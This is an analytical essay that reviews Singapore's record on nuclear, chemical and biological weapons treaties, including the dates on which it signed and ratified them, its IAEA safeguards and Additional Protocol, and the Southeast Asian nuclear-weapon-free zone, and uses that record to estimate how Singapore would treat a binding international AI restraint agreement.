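# Singapore's nonproliferation record and what it predicts about a binding AI agreement

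## Singapore's position as a port state, and the commitments it has made

Singapore is an island city-state in Southeast Asia with no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (together, weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). It runs one of the world's busiest ports for transhipment, which means moving cargo from one vessel or aircraft to another on its way to a third country. Since 1970 it has joined most of the main treaties against WMD. It abstained in 2017 when other states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it signed a treaty on the conventional arms trade in 2014 but has not ratified it.

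This record is evidence about whether Singapore would join and carry out a binding AI restraint agreement, a treaty that would legally limit the development of the most capable AI systems and provide for checking compliance. No such treaty exists, but Singapore has a stake in the question because its authorities have had to deal since 2025 with cases of advanced AI chips moving through the country, and because it proposed a UN convention on AI in September 2026. Its treaty history is indirect evidence, since it concerns other technologies, and includes only about ten commitments. It is probably still better evidence than speeches because it shows what Singapore did after making a promise.

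### Why a state with nothing to disarm matters

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore*, a country profile from a project that tracks support for the nuclear ban treaty, lists no nuclear facilities, no stocks of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no production of either. In *Singapore's Safeguards Experience*, a presentation he gave as director of the national radiation protection centre, Koh says that the country's power stations burn gas and oil and that it has no research reactor. Hospitals, factories and universities use radiation sources, but there is very little nuclear material in the country, so a treaty that only forbade Singapore to build weapons would change almost nothing there.

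Singapore can affect other states' programmes, though. Suppose a government under sanctions wants high-strength aluminium tube for uranium centrifuges. The tube is a dual-use good, since it also goes into aircraft parts. A manufacturer would turn down an order from that government's nuclear agency but might well fill one from a trading company registered in Singapore that pays through a Singapore bank. The container arrives in Singapore and leaves on another ship with new papers, and the manufacturer never learns where it went. Most of the steps in such a chain look like ordinary business, and nearly all the other containers in the yard hold ordinary goods.

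Nonproliferation work in Singapore falls mainly on customs officers, bank compliance staff and freight companies. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament* page reflects this by naming, alongside the weapons treaties, the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and WMD proliferation. The ministry also claims that Singapore was the first country in Southeast Asia to set up a stringent export control system.

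A port that smugglers are known to use invites suspicion from the states whose goods pass through it, but one that inspects too much cargo loses business to its neighbours. Singapore's government acknowledged both pressures in a statement to an arms trade conference in Geneva in August 2026. Singapore (2026) accepted that a "global transit and transhipment hub" has an important role in regulation, then argued for a balance between treaty obligations and legitimate trade. The conference concerned conventional arms, which states have a recognised right to buy, so the same balance need not apply to WMD goods. The statement still shows how Singapore thinks about rules that slow down cargo.

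### Signature, ratification, law and political commitment

States usually join a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. According to AMP EID's *Singapore*, an entry in a database of health and biosecurity policies, a state that has signed has not yet consented to the treaty's obligations, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification makes those obligations legally binding on the signatory. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization and joining the BWC*, each state follows its own constitutional process, often including a vote in parliament, and then gives a document to the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records.

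A state can hand over its acceptance of a treaty with a short letter. In September 2025, Goh (2025) sent Thailand the document by which Singapore accepted an addition to the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, using a three-sentence letter titled *Deposition of Singapore's Instrument of Acceptance to the Addendum to the Treaty*. The zone's commission had adopted the addition four months earlier. A state that did not sign a treaty in time can usually accede, which combines signing and ratifying in one step.

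Ratifying a treaty binds a state towards other states, but most treaties need an implementing law before officials can enter a private warehouse or demand a company's records. Singapore ran into this with the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and wider access than a basic inspection agreement does. Koh reports that an IAEA advisory mission told Singapore in December 2006 to amend its radiation law or pass a new one. The July 2007 replacement gave inspectors the power to visit declared and undeclared sites.

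A political commitment is a public undertaking between states that has no legal force. Singapore's main example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-launched arrangement whose participants pledge to stop shipments suspected of carrying WMD-related cargo. A state joins by endorsing a set of principles, without ratification or a depositary, and a participant that declines to act breaks no law.

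"Singapore would support an AI agreement" could mean that it would endorse principles, sign a treaty, ratify it, or legislate to implement it, and each needs its own forecast. Singapore could easily endorse principles, or sign a treaty and wait. Ratifying would expose it to claims of breach, and legislating would place duties on companies that could contest them or move their business elsewhere. Each step should be somewhat less likely than the one before, though the order is not fixed. With the Additional Protocol, the law came nine months before ratification.

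### The commitments and their dates

The table lists nine commitments in order of signature, with the Proliferation Security Initiative last because states do not sign it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA uses accounting, reports and inspections to check that no nuclear material goes to weapons. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban those two classes of weapon. The zone treaty keeps nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia, the test ban prohibits nuclear explosions, and the Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for exports of conventional arms.

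| Commitment | Signed | Ratified | Gap | Main implementing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 Feb 1970 | 10 Mar 1976 | 6 years 1 month | Radiation controls from 1973; Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 Jun 1972 | 2 Dec 1975 | 3 years 5 months | Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005 |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | 18 Oct 1977 | In force on signature | None | Radiation controls from 1973 |
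| Chemical Weapons Convention | 14 Jan 1993 | 21 May 1997 | 4 years 4 months | Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000 |
| Southeast Asian zone treaty | 15 Dec 1995 | 27 Mar 1997 | 1 year 3 months | – |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 14 Jan 1999 | 10 Nov 2001 | 2 years 10 months | – |
| Additional Protocol | 22 Sep 2005 | 31 Mar 2008 | 2 years 6 months | Radiation Protection Act 2007 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 5 Dec 2014 | Not ratified | 11 years 10 months so far (October 2026) | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 and two other acts |
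| Proliferation Security Initiative | No signature | No ratification | – | None required |

The foreign ministry names no separate statute for the zone treaty or the test ban, hence the dashes.

Published lists disagree on some of these dates, and one of the errors would change the gap between two of them by most of a year. A reference page from the NUS Centre for International Law, *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, gives 5 December 1970 as the date Singapore signed the NPT. Britain, one of the treaty's three depositaries, records the date as 5 February in the UK Parliament's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons [Moscow Version]*, and Koh also gives February. The December date cannot be right, because the treaty came into force on 5 March 1970 and after that day a state could only accede.

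For the Biological Weapons Convention, the dates differ because it too has three depositaries, and a government may file its papers in London, Moscow and Washington on different days. The American status list, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, gives April 1992 for Indonesia's ratification. The British list, a copy of which the Federation of American Scientists hosts under the same title, gives February. The two lists agree on both of Singapore's dates.

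The IAEA is the other party to the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, and its *Singapore* page is the authority for both. Thailand is the depositary for the zone treaty, and Singapore's date for that treaty comes from *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* in the treaty database of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for the remaining three treaties. On the test ban, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* matches the NUS Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, which draws on the UN's own collection.

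The dates for the chemical convention come from the *Republic of Singapore* page of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty. They are consistent with the rule that the convention takes effect for a late ratifier thirty days after it files its papers, since Singapore filed on 21 May 1997 and the convention took effect for it on 20 June. Some lists may show 6 December 2014 for Singapore's signing of the Arms Trade Treaty because its Ministry of Defence published its notice, *Singapore Signs Arms Trade Treaty* (2014), that day. According to the notice, the ambassador signed in New York on 5 December, US time.

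### What the gaps suggest

Singapore signed seven of these instruments subject to later ratification and has ratified six. The median gap between signing and ratifying those six was a little over three years, and the longest, for the NPT, was just over six. Singapore signed the seventh, the Arms Trade Treaty, nearly twice that long ago and has not ratified it. The Ministry of Defence's *Fact Sheet* (2014) described Singapore as able to comply and already working on domestic implementation, but the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page still lists it among 25 signatories that have not become parties, against 118 states that have. In 1975, the dates alone could not have shown whether the NPT would also remain unratified. So if Singapore signed an AI treaty and had not ratified it three or four years later, the delay would be normal and would be little evidence either way. After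 about seven years, it would start to suggest that Singapore might not ratify.

A long gap between signature and ratification can come from reluctance or from preparation. For the Additional Protocol it was at least partly preparation, because Koh documents an inter-agency working group, the IAEA mission and the new statute during that period. He gives no comparable account of the NPT's six years. The other statutes in the table show that Singapore does not always pass the necessary laws before it ratifies. The chemical weapons act came three years after ratification, and the biological agents act came thirty years after.

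Singapore ratified all four treaties after most of the other states whose participation mattered had committed themselves. It ratified the NPT six years after the treaty came into force, the Biological Weapons Convention about eight months after, and the Chemical Weapons Convention three weeks after. The zone treaty needed seven ratifications to take effect, and the NUS Centre for International Law lists Singapore's on the same day as Cambodia's, after those of six other states.

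Singapore's ratification of the test ban treaty, which is still not in force, is at most a weak exception. Singapore told a 2001 conference on the treaty that it had just become the 85th state to ratify. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified, and Singapore is not one of them, so its ratification signalled support but could not bring the treaty's obligations any closer. On this evidence, Singapore would be more likely to join an AI agreement that the United States and China had already ratified than to go first, though a handful of cases is thin support.

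There are two problems with reading too much into these numbers. First, the gap starts at signature, so it leaves out the time Singapore took to sign. Singapore signed the test ban more than two years after the treaty opened, and the Arms Trade Treaty eighteen months after. Second, a treaty joined by accession has no gap. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which is relevant to a port because it covers nuclear material in transport, opened in 1980, and the IAEA lists Singapore as acceding in September 2014. The table would show no delay for a treaty Singapore joined 34 years after it opened.

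The other problem with Singapore's high ratification rate, six treaties out of seven, is selection. It counts only treaties Singapore chose to sign, so it leaves out the nuclear ban treaty. The rate therefore estimates how likely Singapore is to ratify a treaty it has signed. Whether Singapore would sign an AI restraint agreement is a separate and probably harder question.

### Four questions for each commitment

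Dates alone cannot settle how much a commitment meant, so each case needs the same four questions.

A state gives up little by accepting a ban on weapons it never planned to build, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how it would treat a more demanding ban. The burdens considered here include expense, delay at the port, obligations on private firms and friction with trading partners. A light burden does not guarantee acceptance, however. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor judges Singapore's conduct compatible with every prohibition in the nuclear ban treaty, yet Singapore has abstained in votes on the treaty year after year.

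The table partly shows how long it took, but the answer needs adjusting for the time before signature and for what Singapore was doing in between.

A statute with offences and powers of search is a much stronger commitment than a ministerial statement, and harder to let lapse quietly. It also matters whether Parliament passed a new law or the government relied on an existing one. Koh, for example, reports the IAEA mission's view that the existing strategic goods law was enough for the protocol's rules on dual-use equipment, so only nuclear material needed new legislation.

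The outside inspection Singapore has accepted is the closest parallel to a binding AI restraint agreement, which would have to let somebody check what happens inside data centres and the companies that run them. Singapore's commitments differ widely on inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, while the Additional Protocol brought IAEA staff to Singapore in August 2009, seventeen months after it took effect. Singapore had invited them, and they visited places it had not been obliged to declare.

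## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspection

The NPT gives its members unequal duties. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which exploded nuclear devices before 1967, may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and to let the IAEA verify this. In return, those members are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology and to disarmament by the five. In *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor* (2025), Singapore's representative to the UN called this balance the treaty's "core bargain" and argued that failure on one part holds back the others.

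Article III of the treaty requires inspection of members without nuclear weapons, but not of the five weapon states. Each of these members must conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in all its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it carries them out. The IAEA's *Texte de l'accord du 18 octobre 1977 entre Singapour et l'Agence* (1978), the French edition of Singapore's safeguards agreement, reproduces the clause. The IAEA may use its inspection powers only to verify that a state has not diverted material to nuclear explosives.

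Singapore has used peaceful nuclear technology mostly for medicine, industry and training. The Malay Mail (2026) reported in April that Singapore had signed its fourth cooperation framework with the IAEA, which runs from 2026 to 2031 and covers nuclear safety and security, the environment, food safety, health, energy and industrial uses. Singapore can do least about the disarmament part of the treaty's bargain.

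### The 1977 safeguards agreement

Singapore's safeguards agreement came into force on 18 October 1977, about five weeks after the NPT's eighteen-month deadline for states that ratify late.

IAEA inspection resembles an audit. Singapore must keep a national account of its nuclear material, recording what arrives, what leaves and what it uses up. The IAEA checks the account with its own measurements. For each accounting area, it reports the difference between the recorded stock and the stock actually present, with a margin of error. It backs up these figures with containment and surveillance measures, such as seals and cameras. The aim is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity early enough to act on it, and to deter diversion through the risk of detection.

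The agreement also protects the inspected state. The IAEA must ask only for the minimum information it needs, guard commercial secrets and avoid hampering Singapore's economic development. Singapore can have inspectors view especially sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of handing them over. It can also object to a particular inspector, but if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency.

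The IAEA's Board can tell Singapore to take an urgent step before a dispute is settled. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report this under the clause of the IAEA's statute that provides for referral to the UN Security Council. Singapore cannot take this finding to arbitration, although three arbitrators settle most other disputes and their decisions bind both sides.

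A treaty that sent inspectors into AI data centres would need similar confidentiality clauses, because companies would resist inspectors who could take their designs. Singapore accepted such clauses for nuclear material in 1977, though it had no nuclear plant with secrets to protect.

### The small quantities protocol

A small quantities protocol took effect on the same day as the agreement and suspended most of it. These protocols are for states with little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The limits in the standard agreement include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. While Singapore stayed under the limits, only five articles in the agreement's detailed second part applied, and its main routine duty was an annual report on its imports and exports of nuclear material.

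Under this arrangement, the IAEA had little means of checking whether a state still qualified. A state did not have to submit an opening inventory, and the IAEA could not carry out routine inspections. The state had to notify the IAEA of a new facility only six months before nuclear material entered it, by which time construction could have been under way for years. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) records that on 20 September 2005 the Board concluded that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and decided to approve only a stricter version from then on.

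| Term | Singapore's 1977 protocol | Revised standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced regime ends when | Material exceeds the limits or enters a facility | Material exceeds the limits, or the state decides to build or authorise a facility |
| Notice of a facility | Six months before material enters it | As soon as the state decides to build |
| Opening report on nuclear material | Not required | Required |
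| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed |
| Articles of the detailed part in force | 5 | 30 |

The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Under Singapore's 1977 agreement, both parties must accept any amendment. The IAEA's *Agreement of 18 October 1977 between Singapore and the Agency* (2008) records that the change took effect on 31 March 2008, when the IAEA received Singapore's letter accepting it. Some states had not accepted the new text by the end of 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* still urges states with the original protocol to upgrade it, or to give it up if they no longer qualify.

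### The Additional Protocol

Even under a full safeguards agreement, inspectors mainly check the material that a government declares. Iraq had such an agreement in force while it ran a secret weapons programme. An IAEA paper on strengthened safeguards explains that the discovery of this programme, and later events in North Korea, convinced the IAEA that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, but others needed new legal authority, so the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to provide it.

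Under the model text, a state must also declare fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, approved plans for the next ten years, and exports of listed equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit a location on 24 hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples, which may show traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has been removed.

Singapore voluntarily signed the Additional Protocol on 22 September 2005, more than eight years after the Board approved the model. According to the Singapore government's *Singapore Signs the Additional Protocol*, more than 100 countries had already signed. Two days before Singapore signed, the Board had tightened the small quantities protocol. Gafoor, who signed for Singapore, was also its governor on the Board, so the government presumably knew when it signed that the old version of its small quantities protocol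 was being phased out.

Singapore has no fuel cycle, so most of its declarations are short. Equipment exports are the exception, because Singapore is a port and manufacturing centre that handles dual-use goods every day. Koh reports that Singapore sends the IAEA a quarterly declaration on dual-use equipment and an annual one on nuclear material, and that Singapore Customs supplies the export and import data. This trade data is probably the part of the protocol that matters most in Singapore.

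### From signature to ratification, 2005 to 2008

The government named the Ministry of the Environment and Water Resources as lead agency and the National Environment Agency, which the ministry oversees, as the national authority for the protocol. An inter-agency working group under the ministry first met on 4 October 2005, twelve days after the signing. Koh's list of members includes the National Environment Agency, the Health Sciences Authority, Singapore Customs, the Attorney-General's Chambers and the ministries of foreign affairs, home affairs, defence, and trade and industry. The protocol involved customs records, warehouse searches and relations with a foreign inspectorate, so the group included several bodies that had little to do with radiation.

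After several meetings the group decided to ask the IAEA for help. Singapore officers went to the agency in September 2006 to agree on the programme for an advisory mission, then sent it information about Singapore's controls for the visiting team to study in advance. The mission visited from 4 to 8 December and included a one-day course for local officials on accounting for small quantities of nuclear material. It gave advice on the radiation law and recommended that Singapore consider ratifying the Additional Protocol together with the revised small quantities protocol, and implementing both at the same time.

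Parliament passed the new law within six months. The Republic of Singapore Government Gazette's *Radiation Protection Act 2007* (2007) gives 21 May 2007 as the date of passage and 1 July as the start date. According to the National Environment Agency's *Regulatory Information* page, the act prepared for ratification and also transferred the radiation regulator's functions from the Health Sciences Authority to the National Environment Agency. A new centre for radiation protection and nuclear science opened at the agency on the day the act took effect, bringing together the staff and powers that the two protocols would need.

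The *Radiation Protection Act 2007* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2007) defines "Safeguards Agreement" to cover the 1977 agreement and its small quantities protocol, each "as amended from time to time", together with the Additional Protocol. The definition therefore already included the stricter small quantities protocol that Singapore accepted nine months later. The act also has separate sections on IAEA inspectors, the people who may accompany them and warrants for their inspections, so an inspector facing a locked warehouse could seek entry under Singapore's own law.

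Singapore ratified the Additional Protocol and accepted the revised small quantities protocol on the same day, 31 March 2008. On 18 April it filed its first declaration and asked the IAEA to exempt some nuclear material from safeguards, mostly depleted uranium that industry uses as radiation shielding. The IAEA approved the request on 16 May. Inspectors visited in August 2009 and, according to Koh, found no diversion and no undeclared fuel-cycle research. Koh was the regulator describing an inspection of his own country, so his account is not independent evidence, but it fits what else is known about Singapore's nuclear holdings.

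The Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* on Singapore records that Parliament amended the radiation law on 7 July 2014 and that the government joined the physical protection convention on 22 September. In this nuclear case and the earlier one, at least, Singapore changed its law before it took on the obligation.

### What it has cost so far

To meet these commitments, Singapore passed a new statute, reorganised its regulator, and has officials spend some of their time on compliance and regular reports. It closed no plants and cancelled no projects. It can still pursue civilian nuclear projects, because the NPT permits reactors, enrichment and reprocessing as long as the material stays under safeguards.

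In that respect the NPT is a poor model for a binding AI restraint agreement, because such an agreement would restrict development of the technology itself, and a state with AI ambitions could lose something it wanted. A treaty more like the NPT would let Singapore build any AI system it liked, provided inspectors could check what the system was for. Singapore's record is much better evidence about that kind of treaty.

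Singapore has stayed out of several IAEA treaties that might require more of it. As of February 2026, the IAEA lists it as a non-party to the convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste and to the agency's main conventions on liability for nuclear accidents. These treaties matter mainly to states with reactors, so Singapore's absence is little evidence of its attitude today. The government would probably have to reconsider them if it decided to build a reactor.

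### Whether a reactor would change the cost

Singapore is studying whether to adopt nuclear energy but "has not made a decision," according to the Energy Market Authority's *Singapore to Undertake IAEA Review by International Experts* (2026). In May 2026 the government announced that an IAEA team would assess the country's readiness from 2027 through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review. The release says the review is meant to determine whether Singapore can make an informed decision about advanced nuclear technology. The review's framework covers 19 areas, including nuclear safety, radioactive waste and emergency planning.

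Singapore first completes a self-evaluation report and then hosts visiting experts for a week of interviews, after which the experts produce observations and recommendations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore to undertake assessment by international energy body*. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam have all had such a review without making a final decision to deploy nuclear power, so the review alone is weak evidence that Singapore will build a nuclear plant. The Straits Times' *S'pore to undergo review by UN atomic watchdog in 2027* describes two more phases for a state that goes ahead, one before it invites construction bids and another before it starts up its first plant.

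The 2027 team will judge whether Singapore is competent, and Singapore can ignore its advice without breaking any law. In a safeguards inspection, by contrast, inspectors check whether a state has kept a promise, and the Board can act on what they find. But according to CNA's *IAEA experts to start assessing in 2027 Singapore's nuclear infrastructure readiness*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised to share the team's findings with the public, including any risks identified, and to accept a conclusion that nuclear power was not right for Singapore.

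The review will leave Singapore's safeguards duties unchanged, but a decision to build a reactor, or to authorise someone else to build one, would change them. Under the revised small quantities protocol, that decision would end the reduced regime, and Singapore would have to notify the IAEA and supply design information well before any fuel arrived. The suspended parts of the 1977 agreement would then apply, including regular inspections of the plant. Under the 1977 version of the protocol, the government could have waited to notify the IAEA until six months before it brought in nuclear material. By accepting the revision in 2008, Singapore agreed to earlier scrutiny of any reactor it might one day want.

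Foreign suppliers would add conditions too. In July 2024 Singapore signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, known as a 123 Agreement. The Star's *Singapore signs pact with US to deepen understanding of nuclear reactors, safety* (2024) reports that partners in such agreements must follow IAEA standards on the use and security of nuclear material and accept limits on reprocessing it or passing it on. In return, Singapore gets detailed information that the United States keeps under export control. Singapore has since signed a nuclear memorandum with China, which Nuclear Engineering International reports includes cooperation on safeguards. So Singapore seems willing to accept further limits when they come with access to technology.

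It will probably not be possible to see how Singapore behaves under expensive nuclear inspection before governments negotiate an AI treaty. Based on other countries' experience, Wong estimated that preparation and construction would take "well over 15 years", which would mean no operating reactor before the early 2040s, although the heavier safeguards would begin earlier, once Singapore decided to build. Preparations are under way. CNA's *Singapore approaching nuclear energy with 'open mind' but mindful of constraints* reported that the environment minister, Grace Fu, told the IAEA's General Conference on 14 September 2026 that Singapore's own assessments would cover safeguards as well as safety and cost. Two weeks later, CNA's *Singapore reshapes government teams, steps up hiring* (2026) reported that agencies were recruiting nuclear specialists.

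### What Singapore asked of others in 2026

NPT members hold a review conference roughly every five years, most recently in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. In Singapore's statement on the second day, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor described the treaty as being under "unprecedented strain" (Gafoor, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor*).

His requests on safeguards closely matched what Singapore had already done. He called on every NPT member without a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol to conclude both and implement them without delay, and said that states that already had them must comply. He applied this to Iran, arguing that its obligations remained binding despite the conflict in the Persian Gulf, and that nobody should tie them to political demands going beyond its safeguards agreement. This seems to leave Iran no excuse for suspending inspection and other governments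 no justification for adding conditions. He urged North Korea to return to the treaty. He also wanted strong export controls that did not hamper legitimate trade, a qualification Singapore attaches to most of its statements on the subject.

He proposed no penalty, such as a ban on nuclear supplies, for a state that declined the Additional Protocol. Singapore wants the protocol to become universal by persuasion, or at least it did not ask for stronger measures at this conference.

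Gafoor was blunter about disarmament, telling the nuclear-weapon states to make "time-bound, transparent, irreversible and verifiable" cuts and saying that the growth and modernisation of their arsenals went against their duty under Article VI. The conference then failed to agree on a final document. Trajano, in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was the third consecutive failure, after 2015 and 2022. A year earlier, Gafoor had warned that another failure would seriously damage the treaty's relevance and integrity.

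Singapore has nonetheless met its own obligations under the NPT and taken on more, while, in its view, the nuclear-weapon states were neglecting theirs. A restraint agreement on AI might well be unequal too, with lighter duties for the few states that already have the strongest systems. The NPT record suggests that inequality alone would not keep Singapore out, though Singapore would probably object to it regularly.

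### Whether easy compliance counts for anything

A sceptic could argue that Singapore's good record and its advice to others require no sacrifice, because it has nothing for inspectors to find. This is largely true of the NPT itself and the 1977 agreement. Any state that did not want a bomb could have signed them, and the original small quantities protocol then removed most of the inconvenience.

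The steps Singapore took after joining the NPT are harder to explain as an attempt only to get credit for membership, because it could have skipped all of them. It adopted the Additional Protocol, which was optional. It also accepted the revised small quantities protocol when it could have kept the less demanding old version. It asked for the 2006 advisory mission and invited the 2009 inspectors to places outside its declarations. In October 2022 it hosted a ten-day review of its radiation regulator, which the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Singapore* (2022) covers.

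These steps still placed only a light burden on Singapore, which limits how much they can show. As a rough illustration, suppose that a government willing to bear real burdens would accept the optional layers nine times in ten, while one willing to take on only light duties would accept them six times in ten. Someone who began with even odds between these two descriptions of Singapore should then put about 60% on the first. These inputs are guesses. A reader who thinks the 2007 law and the customs reporting were a serious nuisance would lower the six and end up with a higher percentage, but lowering it to five gives only about 64%. Reaching 75% would mean assuming that seven in ten governments of the second kind would have refused.

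Singapore may have accepted the extra layers to protect its trade as well as to support a principle, since a port that handles dual-use goods gains from being above suspicion. If so, its response to AI inspection would depend heavily on whether its main trading partners wanted the inspectors there, though the commitments would be no less reliable.

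## The nuclear-weapon-free zone Singapore joined and the nuclear ban treaty it did not

Singapore ratified the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty only fifteen months after its prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, signed it in Bangkok. It abstained in the vote on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) and has not signed it since. Both treaties forbid their members to make, own, test or use nuclear weapons, and Singapore has never tried to do any of these things, so this prohibition cannot explain why it joined one treaty and not the other. The more likely explanations are differences in how the treaties handle foreign warships, other agreements and the states that have nuclear weapons.

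### What the zone treaty forbids, and where

The *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (Centre for International Law, 1995) bars members from developing, acquiring, possessing, controlling, stationing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. It also bars them from letting another state develop, possess, station, test or use such weapons on their territory.

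The second list leaves out transport. The treaty defines stationing as deploying, installing, stockpiling or storing, so a foreign warship that called at Singapore for a few days with nuclear weapons aboard would probably not be stationing them there. Article 7 supports this reading, since it lets each member decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft and does not require the member to ask what they carry. Singapore could therefore keep receiving foreign navies after it joined.

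Article 2 protects shipping more broadly by providing that nothing in the treaty may prejudice any state's rights under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. These include innocent passage (the right to cross another state's coastal waters peacefully) and transit passage (a stronger right to pass through international straits). Singapore's economy depends on shipping through one such strait.

The zone is unusually large because it includes the continental shelves and exclusive economic zones of ten Southeast Asian states as well as their land, coastal waters and airspace. An exclusive economic zone is the water up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources. But members must keep other states' nuclear weapons out of only their "territory", which excludes the exclusive economic zone. The wider area matters to members mainly because they may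 not dump radioactive waste anywhere in it. It matters much more to the nuclear-armed states, because the treaty's protocol asks them not to use nuclear weapons anywhere in the zone.

Members also accepted duties on civilian nuclear technology. Before starting a nuclear power programme, a member must put it through a safety assessment that meets IAEA guidelines. It must show the assessment, apart from confidential material, to any other member that asks, so Malaysia or Indonesia could request Singapore's if it decided to build a reactor. Members also may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply.

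### How members can check on each other

The treaty relies first on IAEA safeguards, which every member must accept. Members also report significant events to an executive committee of senior officials, which answers to a commission of their foreign ministers. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the committee.

A member that is not satisfied with the explanation can request a fact-finding mission, stating its doubts, the location and the articles at issue. The committee has three weeks to decide whether the request is in order and not frivolous, and neither state involved takes part in the decision. If the request passes, the committee sends three IAEA inspectors who are nationals of neither state. The proposed date must be no more than three weeks after the inspected state receives the request. That state must give the inspectors prompt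 and unimpeded access to the location, though it may shield sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

The committee then decides whether a member has breached the treaty, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. A member in breach must correct it within a reasonable time. If it does not, the foreign ministers can go to the IAEA and, where peace is in danger, to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If a member refuses to admit the inspectors, the treaty provides only for a meeting of the foreign ministers.

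On paper, Singapore accepted quite a demanding form of inspection, because a neighbour could trigger it and Singapore would have no vote on whether it went ahead. How the procedure would work in practice is much less clear. The chronology in *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, lists no such mission between 2007 and 2024. An AI treaty would probably need a way for one member to demand a check on another. Singapore's signature on the Bangkok Treaty is modest evidence that it would accept such a provision, at least among neighbours who seldom accuse each other in public.

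### Why the nuclear-armed states stayed out of the protocol

The protocol is open to China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Each would promise to respect the treaty and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members or within the zone. None signed in the thirty years after 1995. According to ASEAN, this is the only nuclear-weapon-free zone whose protocol the five have yet to sign and ratify.

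They object to the protocol's reach. Several governments have overlapping claims in the South China Sea, so a state that promised not to use nuclear weapons in the members' exclusive economic zones would not know exactly where its promise applied. A ban on use within the zone could stop a submarine there from firing at a target far outside it. The five also worried that the treaty might restrict nuclear-powered ships on the high seas, despite the clause that protects rights under the law of the sea.

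According to NTI, the United States also disliked the legally binding form of the promise and found the wording on port calls ambiguous. It wanted nuclear-armed signatories to have a right of representation before the bodies that run the treaty.

Sources disagree about which governments were the main obstacle. NTI mostly blames the United States and France, while ASEAN's 2025 account mentions reservations by Russia, France and Britain but not the United States. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of part of it. The United States may have softened its position after 2010, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered talks on the protocol, but NTI lists it among four states with reservations in July 2012.

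The two sides came closest to a deal that month. In August 2011 officials from the five nuclear-weapon states had met ASEAN on the subject for the first time in almost ten years. By November the two sides had settled their main differences, and the United States expected to sign in 2012. ASEAN planned a signing ceremony in Phnom Penh for July 2012. Then France, Russia, Britain and the United States put forward reservations, and the zone's commission postponed the ceremony to study them. China had no reservation and was due to sign a separate memorandum with ASEAN, but ASEAN postponed that too. ASEAN held another summit in Phnom Penh in November 2012, but nobody signed then either.

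### China's 2025 undertaking and Singapore's condition

For years ASEAN wanted all five nuclear-weapon states to sign the zone's protocol together and without reservations, so one state's objection could hold up the rest. In July 2023 ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed to explore letting a willing state sign alone if it first promised in writing to attach no reservations.

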